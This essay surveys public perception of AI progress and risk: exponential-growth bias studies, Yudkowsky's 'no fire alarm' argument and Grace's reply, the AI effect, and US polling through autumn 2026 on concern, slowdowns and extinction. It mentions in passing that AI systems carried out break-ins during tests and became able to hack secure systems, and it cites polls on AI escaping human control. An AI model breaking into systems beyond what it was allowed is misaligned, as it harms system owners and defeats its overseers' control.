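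People resisted the conclusion more when it concerned humans, but "rejected" is too strong, because both averages were above the midpoint of the scale. Disagreeing wasn't necessarily irrational, since someone can believe that computers improve by 50% a year now without believing that this rate will last for half a century. The chimpanzee group partly controls for this, because its members had the same reason for doubt. But everyone chose their own starting point, so the two groups were not judging the same numbers.

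Two further studies support the idea that people discount unwelcome futures. Meikle asked 639 people how much they agreed with predictions such as that computers will be able to do most present human tasks by 2060. Adding bad consequences, such as mass unemployment, lowered average agreement from 4.16 to 3.66, while good ones barely changed it (4.15). In the last study, with 909 people, average agreement was 4.09 for a future in which computers help with nearly all jobs and 3.48 for one in which they replace people and cause poverty. Meikle had predicted that faster growth would widen this difference, but found no significant evidence that it did.

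*Unaware and Unaccepting*, a later paper by Meikle and Bonner, reports two experiments on the same theme. The participants, several hundred Americans, again resisted unwelcome conclusions even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves, according to the University of Kansas article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. The article accidentally illustrates the problem by stating that doubling a penny 64 times gives more than $184 billion. The true figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times more.

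According to the same article, motivated reasoning is most common when the facts are ambiguous. If so, public perception should lag for a long time and then change fairly quickly, because people can keep a comfortable belief until the evidence against it is hard to dispute. Motivated reasoning should also delay belief in AI's dangers more than belief in its benefits.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

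Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that people who are waiting for a clear sign that AGI is close will never get one. He started from an experiment, published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students answered questionnaires while the room slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors told to stay calm. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

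Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone acts calm while checking how the others react, and sees only people acting calm. All three students may privately believe there is a fire, but they lack common knowledge of it. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. His argument has five steps:

1. People hold back from acting on an ambiguous danger because they fear looking foolish, and they mistake this feeling for doubt about the danger.
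2. A fire alarm solves the problem by making it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. As evidence of fire it is weaker than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false.
3. Before a major invention, even the people closest to it often can't tell that it is near.
4. People will be able to dispute every sign of AGI short of AGI itself.
5. No event will therefore make it common knowledge that AGI is close, and anyone who waits for one will wait until it is too late.

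Yudkowsky illustrated the third step with two inventors. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he was in charge of the first one. Yudkowsky concluded that an invention feels decades away to anyone who doesn't yet see how to make it, whether it is fifty years off or two. Everyone outside the leading project knows even less, because the date depends on the most advanced knowledge in the field and they have only average knowledge.

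He also thought that AI researchers judged how far off AGI was by how hard their work was with current tools. He estimated that one graduate student in 2017 could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions. One was emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other was scoring 80% on questions about what a pronoun refers to. AI's best score on the pronoun questions rose to about 70% within months.

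The step about inventors is the weakest in Yudkowsky's argument because he chose cases that fit. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky were as close to AI research as the Wright brothers were to flight, and they made the opposite mistake of expecting success too soon. Wright may not have reasoned badly either, since if the chance of success is small and constant each year, the expected date stays distant until the invention arrives. The examples do show that leading researchers' confidence that an invention is far away is poor evidence that it is, and this is most of what Yudkowsky has to show.

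Two surveys about digital minds, neither of which covered danger, give some evidence on whether specialists misread one another. Caviola and Saad asked AI experts to guess their own group's median forecast for the arrival of such minds. The average guess was 32% and the true median was 50%, so these experts overestimated their colleagues' scepticism. Dreksler and colleagues found the reverse in a larger sample. On average, AI researchers guessed that their peers saw about a 44% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034, but the true median was 25%. People evidently misjudge what their colleagues think, but not always in the direction that Yudkowsky's argument requires.

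### Grace's reply

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) tentatively accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but she rejects the second step, pointing out that people often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in 1979, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

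She thinks an alarm helps mainly by giving people something to point to. Housemates may laugh at someone who goes to look for a fire because they alone smell smoke, but if an alarm is ringing, that person can give it as their reason. Evidence of this kind comes in degrees and doesn't need to reach everyone at once. Some already existed for AI by 2021, when a worried person could mention an impressive program or a survey in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance of catastrophe.

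Grace therefore expects concern to grow gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, making it easier for others to follow. Most changes of opinion happen this way; for example, no single event made it embarrassing to believe the world is flat. She still thinks fear of embarrassment makes society react too slowly, and that people should correct for it in themselves.

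Yudkowsky's defenders can fairly reply that few dangers have alarms because someone has to build them, and that this is the problem. They can add that people practise leaving buildings from childhood, but nobody has practised responding to AGI. Both points support building an alarm more than they support the claim that people can't act without one.

If many people are hiding their concern, public opinion can change very suddenly, whereas on Grace's account concern would rise more slowly, over years. In a group of 100 people, the first might speak up unprompted, the second after one other person has, the third after two, and so on, until all 100 have spoken. But if the second person waits for two others instead, only the first ever speaks. Because such a small difference can determine how many people speak up, the date of a sudden change is nearly impossible to predict.

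Latané and Darley leaned towards another explanation, which Grace mentions. They thought people who see others looking relaxed conclude that the smoke is harmless. If so, people aren't hiding concern that an alarm would let them express, and they would say they were calm even in an anonymous poll.

### The argument after the warnings of 2026

Embarrassment no longer keeps specialists quiet, as Paul Christiano's warning of disaster and Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast show. Yudkowsky had thought it might become acceptable to say that AGI was 10 or 15 years away only shortly before the end, so either he overestimated how embarrassing such claims would be or the end is very near.

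The claim that people can dispute every sign has held up best. METR's finding that AI research at Anthropic had sped up is about as close to an official warning as anyone has produced, and people immediately disagreed about how large the speedup was and what caused it. The break-ins by AI systems were harder to dispute, but they show that the systems can hack and provide little evidence about how close AGI is.

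His point about outsiders also fits what happened. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster progress for months before METR's report surprised forecasters elsewhere. If those insiders are right, this counts against the idea that even insiders can't see an invention coming, but nobody can check whether they are right until the AI they expect arrives or fails to arrive.

Of the argument's steps, the conclusion that people won't act without common knowledge has fared worst. OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic delayed its next model while specialists still disagreed by decades about when AGI would arrive. This looks more like Grace's gradual escalation. Yudkowsky could answer that delays of weeks or months are far too short, and if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a gradual process has little time left to work.

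### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars as things that many people once thought would show that AGI was imminent. AI has now done them all, but most people didn't conclude that AGI was imminent.

AI enthusiasts complain that sceptics raise the standard every time a machine meets it, which would explain why public perception falls behind. Another explanation is that the tests were poor and people sensibly dropped them. Yudkowsky gives a good reason to expect poor tests. Nobody knows in advance which impressive tasks have an easy shortcut, and machines will manage those tasks first. When a machine succeeds, we therefore learn something about how easy the task was as well as about the machine.

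The second reading fits chess well but Go less well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with methods that were hard to apply to anything else, so its win mostly showed that a computer could play great chess without being generally intelligent. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, relied on much more general methods, so people who treated it as another Deep Blue were dismissing real evidence.

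People may reject the Turing test for good reasons or because a machine has passed it. A model can win partly by using slang, which is a good reason to doubt that winning shows intelligence. John Searle objected to the test decades before any machine passed it, so he didn't change his standard in response to the result. Someone who accepted the test until 2025 and rejected it afterwards is more likely to have done so.

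The view that the milestone was a poor test of capability is hardest to defend for Olympiad mathematics. Forecasters had thought a gold medal was a long way off, and the language models that reached that standard in 2025 belong to the same family as those that write programs and answer legal questions. A sceptic can still say that Olympiad problems have known answers, while research requires new ideas. Benjamin Todd made that distinction before OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so he didn't invent it to dismiss the claim. If the proof holds, sceptics will no longer be able to rely on that distinction.

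Researchers could separate the two readings by asking people now which achievements would change their minds, then asking the same people again after AI has managed one. Without such records, it is easy to conclude that people changed their standards when the earlier and later opinions came from different people. People never widely agreed on any of the old tests, and those who dismissed the victory at chess may not be the ones who had proposed chess as a test.

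The AI effect implies that public perception will shift very slowly, or not at all. Each success causes some surprise and then becomes ordinary, so people can live with machines that do everything they once said required intelligence and still say that machines don't really think. The effect should have less influence on fear, because someone can deny that breaking into a bank's computers takes intelligence and still worry about their savings.

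### Free chatbots and hard-to-see progress

Many people judge AI by a free or outdated chatbot, as Andrej Karpathy complained. A typical new user hears big claims about a chatbot, asks it increasingly hard questions about a subject they know well until it gets one wrong, and then decides it is a toy. Suppose each user asks ten questions and gives up after the first wrong answer. A model that gets 90% right will lose about 65% of these users, one that gets 95% right will lose 40%, and one that gets 99% right will lose 10%. New users' opinions could therefore improve quickly as models become more reliable, but people who gave up two years ago won't notice the improvement.

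Heavy users, by contrast, learn which jobs a model does well and how to ask, so they get better results. They also forgive an occasional error because the tool is useful overall. The public may then split into two groups with very different experiences of AI, and the average opinion would not describe either group.

Even people who keep using chatbots may miss AI's progress, because much of it is in work that few people do. *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, an essay from early 2025, calls this progress "increasingly illegible". While users laughed at chatbots that couldn't count the letters in "strawberry", the best score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. According to OpenAI, its o3 model beat experts by nearly 20% on graduate-level science questions in their own fields. The day after the company announced o3 in December 2024,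 readers could find headlines in four major publications suggesting that AI progress was slowing down.

AI progress has become harder for the public to notice. Only a few mathematicians can judge a proof about the equations of fluid flow, and they may need years to do so. People who use a chatbot for recipes were already getting good ones, so a much more capable model looks the same to them.

Progress that outsiders can't check is also easy to exaggerate. As evidence that AI was already speeding up research, the same essay cited a paper reporting that scientists with AI tools discovered 44% more new materials. MIT, where the paper's author had been, later reviewed the paper and concluded that it should be withdrawn from public discussion. Readers who trusted the claim overestimated AI's capability because they couldn't check it themselves.

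AI still assisted with only a small share of work tasks at the end of 2025, but there is little evidence that more use would make people's beliefs about it accurate. When researchers randomly assigned people to do simple tasks with or without AI, those who used it became worse at judging how much time it saves, and went on to use it more. This fits the idea that using AI raises people's opinion of it, and suggests that their opinion can rise too far.

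The comparison between Anthropic's staff and the American public also gives reason to doubt that limited exposure to AI is the main cause of the lag. Few people have more exposure to advanced AI than the staff, yet they were only about as likely as the public to think that AI could already run a scientific study. However, the two groups could have reached the same figure for different reasons, and one question about science is weak evidence about programming or hacking, where the staff see the most progress.

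If public perception lags because people have little exposure to AI, it should shift suddenly when companies release new products. ChatGPT made many people aware of AI within weeks, although the technology behind it had been improving for years. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free model in January 2025 that reasoned before it answered, many people probably encountered that kind of system for the first time. Between such releases, opinion may hardly change while capability keeps rising. Advances in mathematics and programming will probably cause fewer of these shifts than advances in conversation did, so perception of those abilities could lag until they affect people's jobs or finances.

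## How quickly has the public come to see AI as dangerous?

Worry about AI rose suddenly and then levelled off among Americans, the public polled most on this subject. The share who felt more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It was still 52% in June 2026, although AI had become far more capable. Worry has grown again since 2025 on other poll questions, especially among young adults.

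### Questions that pollsters have repeated

Rewording a poll question can change the answers more than a year of news does, so only a repeated question can show a trend. The longest series comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The figures below come from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

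| Survey | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, 50 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

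The 2021 question also described AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do (Pew Research Center, 2026). The jump came between two later surveys with identical wording, so that description doesn't explain it. Most of the net change came from people with mixed feelings, whose share fell by ten percentage points.

Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Although results for age groups are less precise than those for the whole sample of 3,488, these changes are probably too large to be due to chance.

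Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The Straits Times' *More than half of the US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that 55% expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. The share was 53% in late September, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as little changed.

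Reuters and Ipsos have asked about AI's effect on society since March 2026. In September, 39% called it negative, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. This was the highest share so far, but the September poll had a margin of error of three points. If August's was the same, the margin for the difference between them is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

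so a three-point rise could easily be chance. Quinnipiac's 11-point rise is too large for that.

Worry about jobs has also grown. In August 2024, Pew found that 64% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years. By June 2026, the share had risen to 71%. Among adults under 30, it rose from 61% to 73%.

Opinion hasn't worsened steadily on every measure. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, found that attitudes towards AI had improved for two years before cooling in 2026. They cooled most among young adults, as in Pew's series. Responses to Pew's main question barely changed while Gallup's results were improving, so the two surveys showed different trends in 2025.

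Almost all of this evidence is American, and opinion may have changed at a different pace elsewhere. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that concern is lower in many of 24 other countries, but that comparison is from one point in time, so it doesn't show how quickly opinion changed in any of them.

### The polls of autumn 2026

By mid-September 2026, companies had disclosed break-ins by their AI systems, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. Several national polls followed. Details of Politico's poll come from The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Details of the poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC come from the Associated Press's report on Boston 25 News. The other new sources are CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and ABC News' *Most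 Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

| Poll | Date and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | 48% would pause AI development and 31% would continue |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Most would slow development but not stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | 55% say slowing down would be good, 13% bad |
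| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | 86% support independent safety standards even if they slow development |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | Published 21 October | 57% say AI is bad for society, 42% good |

Each of these polls found that more people want to slow AI down than speed it up. Support for stopping it varies, partly because the polls offered different choices. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured a pause. Quinnipiac's four options included slowing down, which 47% chose, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Some people who choose a pause over carrying on as before probably just want AI to develop more slowly.

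Answers to questions about China also depend on the choices offered. CBS found that most Americans think the US must develop AI faster than China. But when Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73% put safe development first and 23% put staying ahead of the rest of the world first. A September 2023 survey commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found a similar preference. According to Vox, 67% of voters would have restricted how powerful AI models can become, even at the risk of American companies falling behind China.

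A rise between polls by different organisations is weak evidence of a trend. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59% of voters in a January Fox News poll thought AI was moving too quickly. AP-NORC's figure in September was 64%, but the five-point difference may not mean that worry had grown, because Fox asked voters rather than all adults, and asked in the context of whether the government could regulate AI properly.

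In November, news reports covered a Chapman University survey in which two fears about AI ranked among Americans' ten greatest. The researchers had interviewed people from 7 to 21 April, before the summer's break-ins. Gazzetta's Greek report, *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, correctly says that AI entered the top ten for the first time, but the survey had never asked specifically about AI before, so the ranking doesn't show that fear had risen. None of these polls can show how the public reacted to METR's November report on faster AI research at Anthropic.

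### Why do the extinction figures differ so much?

In polls, the share of Americans who fear that AI could end humanity ranges from about a sixth to almost three quarters. *AI can do a lot of things* (Android Central, 2025) reports an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026.

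| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 63% |
| Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 53% |
| High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 33% |
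| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May to June 2026 | 27% |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 17% |

Quinnipiac published its 73% only three weeks before ABC published its 33%, so a change of opinion is a poor explanation for the difference. Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction could reasonably be "very concerned" and see a "moderate risk", but would probably deny that extinction is likely. They would count towards the 73% and the 63% but not the 27%, so the 73% doesn't show that most of the public considers extinction likely.

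In the survey covered by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 26% of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, and 17% thought it almost certain. These groups total 63%, but a summary line in the article wrongly says that about two thirds of respondents warned of moderate risk.

Answers also depend on what else the question mentions. When YouGov asked Americans about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, without naming AI, 41% were very or somewhat concerned. That is a smaller share than Quinnipiac found, although anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should logically say yes to YouGov's question too. People may not think of AI until a pollster names it, and Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is also easier to accept than YouGov's "will cause".

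The Yahoo/YouGov poll gives another reason for caution, because majorities accepted predictions that sit badly together:

- 61% thought it likely that AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence.
- 64% thought it likely that AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can.
- 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it.

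If everyone answered every question, at least 24% (61 + 63 − 100) accepted both the first and third predictions. They weren't necessarily contradicting themselves. A system could escape control without being cleverer than people, and someone who is unsure may call two incompatible outcomes "somewhat likely" because neither would surprise them. But people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster offers, especially on subjects they have thought little about. The 53% who called the destruction of humanity likely in the same poll therefore probably include many who were unsure or just inclined to agree.

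### Which dangers do people fear?

Americans worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS found that majorities worried about both, but more people worried about misuse.

ABC asked about each danger separately, and 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The share was 65% for the elimination of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% for greater economic inequality, compared with 33% for extinction. The hacking question didn't specify whether a criminal was directing the AI, so it covers both misuse and loss of control.

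Which concern ranks first depends on the options the pollster lists. In a poll that RealClearPolling described in February, 29% of people named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named the risk of blackouts and 21% named job losses. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports on an April Fox News poll that asked whether AI helps or hurts different areas of life. In that poll, 63% of voters thought AI hurts privacy and 13% thought it helps, while 56% thought it hurts job creation and 21% thought it helps.

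People notice some AI failures more easily than others. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios about a fictional chatbot, based on real incidents. In one, the chatbot failed to name Kenya when asked for African countries beginning with K. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems that arise earlier, such as how developers collect their data. If this applies to danger generally, the public will be slow to notice risks that arise inside AI companies, including break-ins during tests, until someone discloses them.

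People are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but only 49% called it bad for them personally. Quinnipiac's March survey shows a larger gap. It found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good* reports that only 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI could make their own job obsolete. This gap isn't necessarily wishful thinking, because if AI eliminates one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs will be right, and so will most of the people who thought their own job was safe.

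### Does worry affect votes or behaviour?

Few people who expected AI to end humanity treated it as a leading political issue, at least before September 2026. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but nearly all of them (25% of all voters) left AI out of their two most important issues. Only 6% of all voters included it.

Jain's title says these voters "don't care", but they may instead expect extinction far in the future or think that voting can't prevent it. A truck driver who mentioned *The Terminator* to the Associated Press said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Voters also lack an obvious party to support. The Washington Times (2026) reports that voters in an NBC News poll from early March trusted neither party to handle AI, although 57% thought its costs outweighed its benefits. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither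 party on AI.

Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, may affect votes more than fear of extinction does, because residents can object to a particular building and vote against the councillor who approved it. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. By October, ABC found that about two thirds opposed new data centres anywhere in the country. Both polls were taken before the November elections, so they don't show whether anyone's vote changed.

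Worry hasn't stopped people from using AI. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025, Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, said that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, double the share in 2023. About three quarters were willing to let AI help with everyday tasks. Pew's measure of concern about AI hardly changed over those two years. Someone can use a chatbot to write a letter and still think AI is bad for the country.

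### How experts and the public differ

Pew asked more than 5,000 US adults and about 1,000 AI experts the same questions. According to Wiblin, 56% of the public and 25% of the experts were highly concerned about AI causing job losses, while 13% of the public and 51% of the experts were willing to trust AI with important decisions.

It is too early to say which group is right about jobs. AI had caused little measurable change in total employment by autumn 2026, which favours the experts so far, but Pew asked the public about the number of jobs over the next 20 years. The experts may also worry less because they expect to keep well-paid work in a growing industry.

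Nearly 80% of the experts thought that Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27% of Americans said they do. Some of that gap could come from people using AI without realising it.

Yam was struck that only 21% of the public thought AI was overhyped, while 36% thought people were making too little of it and another 36% thought the descriptions were about right. Experts would be wrong to assume that the public dismisses AI as a fad. The public and experts differ more about whether AI's effects will be good than about whether they will be large.

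### What changes people's minds?

The timing of the jump in Pew's series only partly supports the obvious explanation, ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Pew's next survey, which began 12 days later, found 38% of adults more concerned than excited, only one point more than a year earlier. The jump came over the following months, when OpenAI also released GPT-4 and researchers published two open letters about the dangers of AI. No survey separates the effects of these events. In 2023, only about 17% of adults had used ChatGPT, so news coverage and conversation probably changed more minds than direct experience did.

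Films may have prepared people to worry. Yam said that a notable share of those who described AI's risks in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In 1999, 62% of Americans told Pew that they liked having access to so much information through the internet, and some complained about slow connections. Yam suspects that no film had primed them to fear smartphones. But people who already fear AI may mention a famous film because it is a handy example. Another difference, according to Yam, is that people chose to go online, while many feel that AI is coming whether they want it or not.

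The break-ins and warnings of 2026 had little visible effect on answers to the questions that pollsters repeated. People had heard about them, as 69% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown. But Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm in daily life was 55% before these events and 53% after them, and the Reuters/Ipsos measure rose by only three points from August to September.

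These questions may be the wrong ones to detect such an effect, because a person can become much more afraid of extinction without expecting a chatbot to cause them problems in daily life. Measuring the effect of the September warnings would have required asking the same question about extinction shortly before and after them, and none of the autumn polls on extinction had an earlier wave to compare with. Worry about extinction was already common. In July 2023, 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so it is unsafe to attribute Quinnipiac's 73% to the events of 2026.

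Even if worry had risen sharply after an event, that wouldn't prove the event caused the rise. The autumn polls took place during an election campaign, while voters were also arguing about electricity bills and data centres, and any of these could have contributed.

Comparisons between users and non-users have a similar weakness. Gazzetta reports that 46% of people who use AI at least weekly feared it would harm the political process, compared with 55% of those who never use it. Using AI may calm people, or worried people may avoid it. In May, CBS News (2026) found that younger Americans were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses, and suggested that familiarity with AI might be the reason. A month later, Pew found that adults under 30 were just as likely as those aged 30 to 64 to expect fewer jobs.

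Surveying the same people immediately before and after an event comes closer to measuring the event's effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports such a survey from a public lecture at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

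About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| How much people already knew about the topic | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
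|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew little changed their estimates most, and their confidence in their answers also rose most. The groups started with similar estimates, so different starting points don't explain the larger change. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments, but the fall among experts comes from just two people.

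The study is good evidence that the event changed many participants' answers that evening, but weak evidence about the public. People who choose to attend a lecture with that title aren't typical. Before it began, 93% of those surveyed already thought the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Participants may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although they answered anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who left early may have been the least convinced.

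No comparison group heard a different talk, and newcomers might have moved just as far in the other direction after hearing a sceptic. The second survey came straight after the event, so it is unknown whether the change lasted. Soares had a stake in the result because he was measuring the effect of his own argument. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, including the self-selected audience and the single speaker.

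### Several years or several months?

Pew's measure of American concern about AI rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2026, and 14 of those points came in the eight months before August 2023. Quinnipiac's measure rose by 11 points in less than a year. Both went from below half of the public to above it. These changes don't fit well with the claim that people will come to see AI differently only over several years.

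The claim fits young adults better. Their concern rose from 31% to 55% over nearly five years, although eight points of that came in each of the last two years. The national figure also stayed flat for a long stretch, which shows that better AI doesn't automatically produce more worry. The share of Americans more concerned than excited was the same in June 2026 as in August 2023, even though AI had gone from struggling with short programming tasks to completing many that take a person hours.

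People who are more concerned than excited about AI may be thinking of their privacy or their children's homework, not of AI being dangerous. Hacking allows a closer comparison between what people believe and what AI can do. AI became able to break into well-protected systems at some point between February and September 2026, and by October 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems. If they meant that AI can already do this, the public was at most about eight months behind. But ABC asked about risks from the growth of AI, so some people were probably making a forecast. We also can't tell whether most of the public believed this before it was true, because there is no earlier poll that asked the same question.
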